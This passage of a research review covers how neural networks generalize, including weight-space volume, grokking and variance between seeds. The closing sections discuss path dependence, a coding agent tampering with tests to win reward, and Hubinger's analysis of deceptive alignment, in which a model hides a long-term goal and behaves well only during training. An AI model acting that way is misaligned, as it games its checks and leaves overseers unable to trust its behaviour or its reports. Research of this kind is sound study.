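Suppose weight settings with 50% accuracy are 10²⁰ times as common as those with 90% accuracy. With 30 training examples, a setting with 90% accuracy is 1.8³⁰, or about 46 million, times as likely to fit them all as one with 50% accuracy. Among the settings that fit all 30, the less accurate ones still outnumber the more accurate ones by about two trillion to one. With 100 examples, the factor is about 3 × 10²⁵, and the more accurate settings outnumber the less accurate ones by more than 300,000 to one.

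The volume hypothesis can therefore be false for a small training set and true for a larger one, even with the same architecture and task. It also depends on how rare accurate weight settings are, which depends on the rule behind the data. For this reason, Pakman and colleagues argue that volume is not a fundamental explanation. They point out that no region of weight space generalizes in itself, because the same weights can be right under one rule and wrong under another. They favor an explanation based on simplicity bias, meaning that a great many weight settings compute the same simple function, while few compute any particular complicated one. Weights picked at random from those that fit the training data then generalize if the true rule is a function that many of the architecture's weight settings compute.

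### Width and depth

Which functions fill the most weight space depends on the shape of the network. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a model that has to recover a hidden matrix, or table of numbers, from a few weighted sums of its entries. In their experiments the matrix had 25 entries and the model received 15 sums, so many matrices fitted the sums perfectly. The hidden matrix had rank one, meaning that all its rows were multiples of a single row. The model produces its guess by multiplying the weight matrices of its layers together, in some versions with an activation function between them.

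As the layers get wider, guess and check provably becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Each entry of the guessed matrix is the sum of many random contributions, so in a very wide model the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, and fitting the known weighted sums gives no information about the rest of the matrix. The remaining advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√width. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear version, provided the weighted sums are informative enough. In this case, generalization has to come from the training method and its starting point, because the architecture doesn't provide it.

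Greater depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied, one direction comes to dominate the result, so the product is close to rank one. For example, if each layer stretched one direction twice as much as another, ten layers would stretch it 1,024 times as much. If a deep random product also fits the known sums, it is probably close to the hidden matrix. The chance of failure falls in proportion to 1/depth.

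This second theorem works because the hidden matrix has exactly the structure that deep products tend to have. It also assumes linear layers and rescales the weights to keep the size of the product constant. Peleg and Hein found that extra layers made random fits worse on photographs and digits, which is compatible with the theorem if that structure doesn't suit those images. The theorem about width doesn't cover ReLU units.

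### Small networks inside large ones

ReLU networks are the subject of Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They assume that a small network, with width w and depth d, computes the true rule almost exactly. They then consider a larger network, with width W and depth D, and draw its weights at random from all the perfect fits within a fixed range. They proved that, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which this network is wrong is at most about

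w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of training examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The large network has about W² × D weights, so if the small network is small enough, the number of examples needed can be far below the number of weights.

The proof works by showing that copies of the small network take up a great deal of room inside the large one:

1. Choose w units in each layer of the large network and give them nearly the same weights as the small network.
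2. Give every other unit a strongly negative constant term and only weak connections from the chosen units, so that it always outputs zero.
3. Let the weights on all connections that leave these silent units take any value, since they only ever multiply zero.

In each layer, only about w × W of the W² weights then need particular values. If w is 10 and W is 1,000, that is 1% of the weights, and the other 99% are free. Solutions that required exact values for those weights would fill no volume, so Madhow and Wang also prove that the small network computes nearly the same function after small errors in its weights.

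The rest of the argument repeats the calculation from the previous pages in another form. If each constrained weight can lie anywhere in a fraction 1/k of its range, the good copies fill at least about (1/k)^(wWD) of weight space. A setting that is wrong on at least a share t of all inputs fits n examples with probability at most e^(−tn). Once tn is larger than wWD × log k, the good copies fill more space than all the settings that fit the examples but are wrong on at least a share t of inputs.

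The guarantee is too weak to use on real networks. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the formula requires more than 200,000 examples even before constants and logarithms are included, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. The bound also grows with W, so it no longer guarantees anything if the network widens enough while the training set stays the same, and therefore doesn't contradict the result of Alexander and colleagues on width.

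Madhow and Wang extended the theorem to training sets with some wrong labels. A network can fit a wrong label with a narrow spike around that input and still follow the true rule elsewhere, and they proved that such networks also fill a lot of weight space. The bound on the error is at least the share of wrong labels multiplied by the network's width. With a width of 1,000 and one wrong label in a thousand, the bound is at least 1, so it no longer guarantees anything about the error.

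### Volumes around poisoned networks

The calculations so far concern random draws, small networks or binary weights. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the space around ordinary trained networks. They moved from the trained weights in a random direction until the network's outputs had changed by a set amount, and recorded the distance. They used many such distances to estimate the local volume, which is the chance that randomly drawn starting weights would land in the region around the trained weights where the outputs stay nearly the same.

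For a language model with 31 million weights, this chance is estimated at one in 10^360,000,000. Volume is also very sensitive to small differences in distance. In a network with 3.4 million weights, making a region 1% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10^14,700.

To get a solution that generalizes poorly, they trained an image network of that size to classify CIFAR-10 photographs correctly while also rewarding wrong answers on a separate "poison" set of photographs. The poisoned network fitted its ordinary training data but did badly on new images, and its local volume was smaller than that of a normally trained network. Its volume was smaller even when they measured it on ordinary training photographs, which both networks handled equally well. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the other network's at around step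 30,000, when the gap between the loss on ordinary validation photographs and the loss on the poison set also became large.

This is only indirect evidence for the volume hypothesis in a network of realistic design. Random directions tend to miss those in which a region extends furthest, so the estimates are probably too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, but they do not know how close they came to the true values. The estimates also cover the volume around one solution, not the total volume of all solutions of its kind. Poor solutions could fill more space in total if there were enough of them, even with less room around each one.

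In the strongest version of the hypothesis, the probability that training ends at particular weights depends only on their training loss and on how likely a random draw is to produce them. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that volume determines which low-loss region training reaches, while the optimizer affects where in that region it ends.

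### Whether barriers surround memorizing solutions

Even if generalizing solutions fill most of the space, a loss barrier or an entropy barrier might keep a network from moving towards them. With a loss barrier, every route out of the memorizing region passes through weights that fit the training data less well. With an entropy barrier, routes that avoid such weights exist but are so narrow that random movement rarely finds them. If there is neither barrier, the network may just be moving slowly.

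Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that networks move slowly from memorizing to generalizing. Glass forms when a liquid cools so fast that its molecules get stuck before they can settle into a more stable arrangement. They compare memorizing to this rapid cooling and later generalization to a slow relaxation of the glass, with the weights as the molecules and the training loss as their energy.

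*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the measurements behind this account. Generalizing solutions filled much more weight space than memorizing ones. Along the transition between the two, the number of available weight settings did not collapse and the training loss kept falling, so Zhang, Shang and colleagues found no sign of either kind of barrier. They also built an optimizer based on the Wang–Landau method. According to a 2026 conference abstract, it removes the delay in generalizing and finds good solutions with a high weight norm.

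Kozyrev (2025), in *How to explain grokking*, agrees that generalizing solutions lie in the roomier parts of the zero-loss set but thinks an entropy barrier makes them slow to reach. In this theory, a network moves steadily while it memorizes and then wanders at random along the set. A random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so the number of steps needed to generalize should be about the square of the number needed to memorize. Kozyrev notes that this fits the first grokking experiments, where networks took about 10³ steps to memorize and 10⁶ to generalize. But the rule doesn't hold in general. In the weight-decay sweep by Truong, Truong and colleagues, networks that memorized in several hundred steps often generalized within a few thousand, while the rule predicts about 250,000 steps for a network that memorizes in 500.

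Chan and colleagues looked for signs of slow movement in a small transformer that learned to compute x² + y modulo 67. After it had memorized the training examples, its weights moved less than a hundredth as far in every 20 passes as they had at the beginning. The researchers also copied the network and made tiny random changes to each copy. Copies made after memorization kept following almost the same path for a long time.

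They then tried to speed up generalization by swapping weights. Whenever a layer's path had become nearly straight, they picked about 2% of the layer's weights and swapped them in pairs, undoing the swap if it raised the training loss above its initial value. The networks generalized after about 650 passes through the data, compared with about 3,000 for networks trained with weight decay and no swaps. Adding strong random noise to the weights also shortened the delay. Swapping weights doesn't change their norm, and the runs with swaps used no weight decay. This is further evidence that a network can leave a memorizing solution without a force that shrinks its weights.

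However, the experiment does not show whether there was a barrier. Swapping moves the network a long way in one jump, which would help a slow-moving network but could equally carry a network over a barrier.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately created barriers by training three-layer linear networks with weight decay on data with two features. The strength of a feature in these networks is a product of three weights. If all three have the same small value a, the improvement in fit grows with a³, but the weight-decay penalty grows with a². The penalty is larger at first, so the total loss rises before it falls, and a network that has not yet learned the feature is in a local minimum.

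To place networks in this trap, they first trained them with weight decay too strong for one or both features to survive, and then reduced it. All the networks had the same training from then on:

| Start | Passes needed to learn both features |
| --- | --- |
| Random weights | about 10 |
| One feature learned | about 5,500 |
| Neither feature learned | more than 10,000 |

All these starts reached the same solution in the end, but the slowest took more than 1,000 times as long as the fastest. The trapped networks escaped only when the noise from mini-batches happened to push them over the barrier. For this kind of escape, theory predicts

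log(escape time) = a + b × (batch size / learning rate)

where a and b are constants and b increases with the height of the barrier. The measured times fitted this formula well at five learning rates. The dependence is very steep. If halving the learning rate makes the escape ten times slower, halving it again makes it a hundred times slower still.

Some details of the paper are inconsistent. According to its loss formula, learning the second feature lowers the total loss only when weight decay is below about 0.295, but the text gives a strength of 0.32 and a figure caption gives 0.03. The difference between the starting points was measured directly, but the calculated height of the barrier is less certain.

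Noise-driven escape probably doesn't explain ordinary grokking on modular arithmetic. Chan and colleagues trained their transformers on all the examples at every step, which leaves no mini-batch noise, and the transformers still generalized. In the norm-holding experiment on modular addition, a higher learning rate shortened the delay far less than it would if networks were crossing a barrier by chance. The trapped linear networks had also failed to learn a feature and had not memorized anything, so their training error was too high as well.

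Other work on modular arithmetic describes different barriers. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that while the network memorizes, training stays within a few directions and the loss curves more and more steeply in the perpendicular directions. It interprets generalization as an escape from this confinement. Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, report that the generalizing solution lies in a sharp basin that the optimizer cannot enter at first. They also found that equal noise in all directions did not produce grokking, whereas Chan and colleagues found that such noise helped. The two experiments differ in detail, and no one has yet explained the conflict.

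A sharp basin can still be large, because sharpness in this sense describes only the direction in which the loss curves most, while volume depends on all directions together. A solution can be tightly confined in one direction and still have plenty of room in thousands of others.

### Why training can miss a large region

Guess and check finds perfect fits in proportion to their volume, but training follows a path from its starting point. In the two-weight model from the beginning of this report, gradient descent from (3, 2) ends at (1, 0) even if every other point on the line of perfect fits generalizes better. Noise can move the weights further, but a random walk visits regions in proportion to their volume only after it has had time to explore them. Scherlis and Belrose note that this would take unrealistically long for deep networks.

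Random-label starts show the same thing in real image networks. They led plain SGD to poor solutions even though the architecture and the true labels, and therefore the volume of each kind of solution, were the same as for ordinary starts. Conversely, in Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD from ordinary starts regularly reached solutions so accurate that guess and check rarely matched them.

Predicting the result of training requires knowing what share of starting points leads to each kind of solution, which can differ greatly from the share of weight space those solutions fill. Similarly, rain that falls evenly on a landscape may mostly collect in a small lake if the slopes around it are wide enough. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the share of starting points directly, by estimating the size of the region around a starting point from which training still leads to the same final behaviour.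 For now, the most practical way to estimate this share is to train many networks from different random starts and compare them.

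## Comparisons of runs that differ in seed or learning path

Many of the starting points discussed so far were unusual because researchers had deliberately trained them on wrong labels, enlarged them or trapped them. Runs that differ only in their seed show how much an ordinary starting point matters.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% test accuracy. Some exceeded 95%, making over a tenth fewer errors than average. To check whether these seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points above average on the other.

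Most of the variation therefore comes from the limited number of test photographs. Suppose a share eᵢ of the networks gets photograph i wrong, and errors on different photographs are independent. With n photographs,

variance of the test error = (1/n²) × sum of all eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points between seeds, and the measured value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would vary by 0.033 points. Networks trained for just four passes varied more, by an estimated 0.52 points.

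The best and worst of the 60,000 networks were only 1.4 points apart, so none reached a memorizing solution. If random starts led to such solutions more than about once in 20,000 runs, at least one would probably have appeared. But Jordan trained with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmentation, much like the recipe that overcomes random-label starts, so we can't infer from this result how rare bad starts would be under a weaker recipe. Results with plain SGD are somewhat reassuring, since the five random starts of Liu and colleagues differed by only about 0.2 points. The seed also mattered far less than the initial weight size in the sweep by Das and colleagues.

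Fine-tuning can be less stable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model, 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated variation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, so picking the best of several runs makes sense for the larger model.

### Initial weights and example order

Networks with nearly equal accuracy can still give different answers. After 128 passes through the training data, two of Jordan's networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test photographs. Jordan then gave two networks the same seed but multiplied a single starting weight in one of them by 1.001, and they disagreed on 5.14%. Networks that saw the examples in the same order and started with all but one weight identical therefore disagreed almost as often as networks with different seeds.

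Jordan also varied the initial weights, the example order and the random augmentations separately. In runs of 64 passes through the training data, varying the initial weights alone gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points in test accuracy, compared with 0.160 for all three together. Varying either of the other two alone gave about the same result. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether initial weights or example order matters more. Ranking them is not useful for long runs like these, because any small disturbance grows until it produces the full amount of variation. In four-pass runs, though, fixing the order and augmentations reduced the variation.

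Jordan builds on a pattern that Jiang and colleagues found in such disagreements. If 30% of networks label certain photographs as cats, about 30% of those photographs really are cats. When this holds for every class and percentage, two networks disagree, on average, exactly as often as one network is wrong.

### Networks that only memorize

Networks trained on random labels are an extreme case of this. The ones Attri and Guth trained spread their answers for a new photograph evenly over the ten classes, so two of them should disagree about 90% of the time, which is also the error rate of guessing.

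The disagreement also rules out the possibility that every network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image, with all of them measuring similarity in the same way. The networks disagreed even more on new inputs when random pixels replaced the photographs.

Attri and Guth attribute the disagreement to the initialization, but Jordan's results suggest that changing the example order could have much the same effect. With true labels, the data contain regularities that different networks can all learn, so the seed has much less effect.

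### Tests on unfamiliar data

Training data can contain strong regularities and still not determine how a network should answer some questions. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples from the same source, every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

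They then used sentences designed to expose a shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other one. The shortcut fails when subject and object change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the networks scored:

| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
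| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score near zero means that a network almost always follows the shortcut. The seed made a large difference in four of the five rows. In the last row, every network failed, whatever its seed.

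All 100 networks began with the same pretrained BERT weights. Only the example order and the starting weights of a new final layer varied, and that layer holds about 2,300 of the model's 110 million weights. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small differences determine where a network ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the networks that follow the shortcut and those that mostly avoid it in separate basins of the loss. More training of the same kind might therefore not move a network from one group to the other.

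Image networks show a milder version of this. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and estimated how much true accuracy varied between them on different kinds of test image. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same classes. Networks that did well on sketches were no more likely to do well on a set of photographs that also differs from ImageNet, so the seeds did not produce networks that were better in general.

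These networks all do well on new examples from the same source, so none of them is a memorizing solution in the usual sense. The seed affects how they generalize to cases where the training data does not determine the answer, which is why safety arguments about path dependence draw on such results.

### One starting point, two outcomes

In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the starting point and the order of examples varied together. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) come closer to separating the two in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They trained networks to judge whether two objects in an image are the same, using objects such as random closed curves, and then tested the networks on other kinds of object, including handwritten characters and photographs of real objects.

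The best results came from networks pretrained on images with captions. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on the curves five times. Four runs scored nearly 100% on every unfamiliar kind of object, and the fifth did much worse on all of them. When they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on handwritten characters, three runs generalized well and two did much worse.

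They attribute these splits to the order of the examples, because all the runs for each network began from the same pretrained weights. This is probably right, but each network also had a new final layer. If that layer was initialized with different random numbers in each run, the starting weights were not quite identical. Five runs per network are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

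Even so, the pretrained weights alone did not determine a run's outcome. Ootani's pairs of runs that differed only in rounding led to the same conclusion for modular arithmetic.

The same study also shows that the choice of starting weights can matter a great deal. Networks that started from random weights did no better than chance on new random curves, even after training on thousands of images of such curves. Earlier work had found that convolutional networks tend to memorize this kind of training image. Starting from weights pretrained on captioned images raised accuracy on new curves to nearly 100%. In this task, the type of starting weights determined whether a network could generalize at all, and randomness later in training affected how far it generalized.

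### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Five runs can show that results fall into two groups, but estimating the share of runs in each group takes many more. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful seeds rose gradually as networks grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. Someone who trained one network per size would therefore probably see the ability appear suddenly.

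At some network sizes, the seed did not affect the outcome. Single-layer networks failed on the longer numbers regardless of width, although they perfectly added numbers of the lengths used in training.

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My dog can swim" into "Can my dog swim?" Two rules produce this question. One moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Only the second rule correctly turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" All the question examples in training fitted both rules. The training data also included statements with different grammatical structures, and the researchers varied the mix.

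With 80 seeds per setting, most six-layer networks scored 100% on the sentences that separate the rules, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. Training on statements with a suitable structure made networks more likely to learn the correct rule, but some networks learned the wrong one even when all the statements had that structure. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. The data and the size of the network therefore changed the odds of each outcome, and the seed determined the outcome of a particular run.

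To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, with random weights. They trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, copies of the 0.5-billion-weight model split into two groups. One group scored near 0%, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, nearly all the copies scored about 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-weight model did so with only 10% questions.

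The low-scoring group had mostly failed to learn the answer format, so the split is weaker evidence about reasoning or knowledge than the scores suggest. The split isn't just an effect of marking answers right or wrong, though, because the two groups also appeared in the loss on the questions. They did not appear in the training loss, whose distribution across the same 80 copies had a single smooth peak.

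### Language models pretrained from different seeds

Fine-tuned models share most of their starting weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) instead studied language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

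Training was mostly stable, with similar accuracy on standard tests across seeds. The exceptions were two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, in which the loss jumped suddenly and final accuracy was lower. Statistics of the weights in these two runs looked unusual long before their accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably, so their results don't show that a bad run can be identified at its start.

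The models agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa between models peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where the models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. The early peak may not reflect shared knowledge, because the models may all have started with the same wrong answers.

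Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the seeds to compare the probabilities that the models assign to every possible next token. They found four phases:

| Training steps | What the predictions reflect | Similarity between seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 16 | Almost nothing, since all tokens are about equally likely | Hardly changes |
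| 16 to 256 | How common each token is overall | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | The preceding text, for the first time | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | The preceding text, with growing accuracy | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models |

The models' predictions improved throughout training, even while the models grew less alike. Larger models became similar again faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Models trained from different seeds agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, they differed more after training than before it. This fits the fine-tuning results, since the seed again has the most influence where the training data provide the least evidence.

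The trend with size suggests that much larger models might differ less, but 410 million weights is small for a language model. The BERT experiments also show that models can agree on ordinary text and still differ on unfamiliar tests.

### Traces of the seed

Some effects of the starting weights last through training. An untrained language model is already biased toward certain tokens, whatever text it receives, because of its random weights. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these biases as a fingerprint that links a trained model to its seed, and reports that they remain measurable throughout training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes how to compare two trained models when the original weights are not available. The method averages each model's outputs over many inputs, finds the tokens or hidden units with the highest averages, and tests statistically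 whether the two models' biases are related.

Models trained from different seeds can also differ in the text they write. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on identical data and could still tell which one had written a given text, in some cases even when the models differed only in seed.

A trace of the starting weights survives in these models, yet sharing almost every starting weight hardly increased agreement between Jordan's networks. The experiments used different kinds of network and training, but averaging may also explain part of the difference. An average over many inputs can reveal a preference too weak to change more than a few individual answers. Such a trace is therefore good evidence that training has not erased every effect of the starting weights, but it doesn't show that they affected how well the model generalizes.

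### Grokked and steadily trained networks

Two networks can also reach similar accuracy along different paths, one by grokking and the other by improving steadily on training and test data together. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared these networks after training. They kept the data, architecture and regularization the same and produced grokking by enlarging the initial weights.

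One task was addition modulo 113. Both kinds of network represented the numbers with sines and cosines, and most hidden units responded mainly to a single frequency. To measure this, the researchers split each unit's weights into sine and cosine components and calculated

concentration = (sum of the fourth powers of the components) / (sum of their squares)²

A unit that uses one sine and one cosine equally scores 0.5. The averages were 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones.

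The other task used 16 × 16 grids of up and down arrows from the Ising model, a simple physical model of magnetism. The networks classified each grid as coming from the ordered or the disordered phase. In both kinds of network, the units in the final layer tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring arrows point in opposite directions.

However, the researchers designed this task to favour energy by including ordered grids that a network would misclassify if it relied only on the balance of up and down arrows. Modular addition also seems to have essentially one kind of generalizing solution. The learning path could therefore have little effect on what the networks learned in these tasks, unlike in the sentence tasks, where two rules fitted the training data.

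The paths did affect how efficiently the networks stored their features. Manning-Coe and colleagues removed the smallest weights step by step and measured test accuracy as they went. They defined

compressibility = 1 / (1 − average accuracy over all the removal steps)

A network that keeps perfect accuracy until 80% of its weights are removed, then drops to zero, would score 5. On modular addition, steadily trained networks were more compressible when their initial weights were smaller, but the size of the initial weights made little difference among grokked networks. Compressibility was unrelated to test loss, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal these differences.

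In the most extreme case, a network could lose 95% of its weights with a 5% drop in accuracy, which made it about five times as compressible as the grokked networks. But this case also used ten times as much weight decay, so the learning path wasn't the only difference. The sine and cosine features were also breaking down, so the most compressible networks are not a clear example of the same features in a more efficient form.

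The more moderate effect also depended on the setup. It disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and the Ising task showed no clear link between initial weight size and compressibility. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference talk on the same project, added handwritten digits as a third task and again found the same features on both paths.

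## Arguments about predicting learned behaviour from training

No training set covers every situation a system will meet, so developers would like to predict what a network will do in situations its training data don't settle. One method is to follow the training run and watch what the network learns first. Another is to ignore the run and work out which solution the data and architecture favour. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) argue in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* that the right method depends on how sensitive a finished model's behaviour is to the details of its training.

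### What path dependence covers

If path dependence is high, a trait that a network has halfway through training will probably still be there at the end. Developers could then test a model early, while it is simpler, and steer it with a small early change. But two laboratories following nearly the same procedure might get models that behave differently. If path dependence is low, later training can remove traits found in an early test, but similar runs should produce similar models.

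Hebbar and Hubinger break the idea into eight claims. Under high path dependence:

- Runs with different seeds give different models.
- Small changes to the training setup also change the result.
- The finished models fall into distinct groups rather than along a spectrum.
- A network joins one of these groups early and stays in it.
- The state of a network in mid-training predicts its final behaviour.
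- Early interventions have lasting effects.
- Circuits that form early survive to the end.
- No fixed measure, such as simplicity, determines which model is likelier. One has to work through the order in which the network learns things.

They suspect that these claims tend to be true or false together, but they have no proof and are mostly agnostic about which. Jordan's results with image networks suggest that one claim can be true while another is false, because tiny changes altered many individual answers while true accuracy barely varied.

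The post mostly proposes possible mechanisms and offers less experimental evidence. An early feature can remove the gradient that another feature would need to develop, which would make path dependence high. Transitions like grokking would make it low because they replace early circuits.

One commenter gave a small example of high path dependence. A two-layer network 500 units wide learned one decision boundary without regularization and another with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. When the penalty applied for only about the first 100 steps, the network learned a third boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 more steps.

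Another commenter replied that this shouldn't count as path dependence if almost every random start leads to the same result without the intervention. The disagreement is partly about what the term means, but it matters in practice. Random-label starts show that networks can agree across ordinary seeds and still reach a different result after a deliberate change. A developer can therefore compare seeds to check whether a rerun will give the same model, but not to check whether an earlier training stage could have changed it.

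Reinforcement learning may add another kind of path dependence. As a third commenter pointed out, the model's behaviour affects the data it trains on next. In ordinary pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the network predicts. Suppose a coding agent can earn full reward either by fixing the program or by tampering with the test. If it happens to tamper more often at first, more of its rewarded attempts will involve tampering, and training can turn that small early difference into a habit.

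### Deceptive alignment in both cases

In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger applied both kinds of reasoning to one feared outcome. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own and behaves well during training only so that it can pursue that goal later. During training it acts just like a model that really has the intended goal, so its training performance can't reveal the difference. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly in training:

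| Kind of model | Why it performs well | Change needed during training | What its weights must specify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internally aligned | Its goal is the training objective | Perfect its goal before it understands its training | The whole objective |
| Corrigibly aligned | It tries to find out the objective and follow it | Learn exactly where to look for the objective | Where to look |
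| Deceptively aligned | Good performance serves another long-term goal | Extend an existing goal into the long term | Any simple long-term goal |

Hubinger analyses high path dependence by asking which change to the network is smallest and improves performance fastest. Early in training, a network has rough goals that only correlate with the objective, such as running to the right in a game where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Refining these goals brings diminishing returns, so the network probably learns how its training works before the goals match the objective perfectly. Extending a rough goal into the long term is then a small change, and it gives the network a reason to use everything it knows about the objective.

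If path dependence is low, the route training takes has little effect on the final model, so Hubinger compares the possible models' simplicity and speed instead. The deceptive model is the simplest, because it can have almost any long-term goal. It is also slower, because it has to work out that good behaviour serves that goal. Hubinger doubts that favouring fast models would prevent deception, since networks only just large enough to fit their data often generalize badly. He concludes that training favours deception whether path dependence is high or low, and he thinks low is slightly more likely.

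The evidence for both high and low path dependence is thin. For high path dependence, Hubinger cites the BERT networks of McCoy and colleagues and reinforcement learning runs that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail under the same settings. For low path dependence, Hubinger cites grokking and a finding by Mingard and colleagues that gradient descent reaches particular models with about the same frequency as random sampling of weights that fit the training data. But modular addition seems to have essentially one generalizing solution, so grokking on that task doesn't show which of several solutions a network would reach. Scherlis and Belrose also think the strongest version of the claim about random sampling is probably false for real networks.

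In a reply to the talk, Robert Kirk questioned whether extending a goal into the long term is a small change, since the network must first be able to plan that far ahead. Kirk also objected to the simplicity comparison. A deceptive model has to represent the training objective somewhere to act on it. An aligned model could refer to the same representation, so its goal might take no more space to specify than the deceptive model's. This seems to me the strongest reply, because it removes most of deception's advantage in the last column of the table.

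David Johnston raised a different problem. The path analysis considers only how each change lowers the training loss, which alone gives no reason to expect a network to generalize at all, whether as intended or deceptively. Predicting generalization also requires an assumption about which perfect fits to the training data are favoured over others, and the analysis doesn't include one.

The simplicity argument also has a counting version, in which deception is more likely because a deceptive model could have many possible goals and an aligned one very few. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning because a similar count would wrongly predict that networks memorize. Far more ways of labelling new photographs are wrong than right, yet ordinary networks generalize. The outcome depends on how many weight settings produce each kind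 of behaviour and how easily training reaches them, and nobody has measured either for deceptive goals.

### Traits that survive later training

Current language models allow a more direct test, because each stage of their training starts from the weights produced by the previous stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Midtraining continues this prediction task on a smaller, selected set of documents. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations, comparisons between answers and often reinforcement learning.

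Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They asked each model to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, as about 1% of the training text, cut this to 9%. After both models received identical post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9% respectively.

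The effect of bad examples did not last in the same way. Documents about harmful AI systems raised the rate to 51% before post-training, but after post-training that model had a lower rate than the one trained on ordinary text. The earliest training did not have an especially large effect. Good examples throughout training led to a final rate of 13.2%, and about a tenth as many, added only at the end of base training, led to 15.2%. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition and used no reinforcement learning.

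OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. One version trained on about 340 million tokens of the good examples from Tice and colleagues, one on the same amount of bad examples, and one on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training with reinforcement learning, without any safety training. On scenarios like those in the training documents, the versions still differed in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the good and bad examples had similar effects, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, the versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

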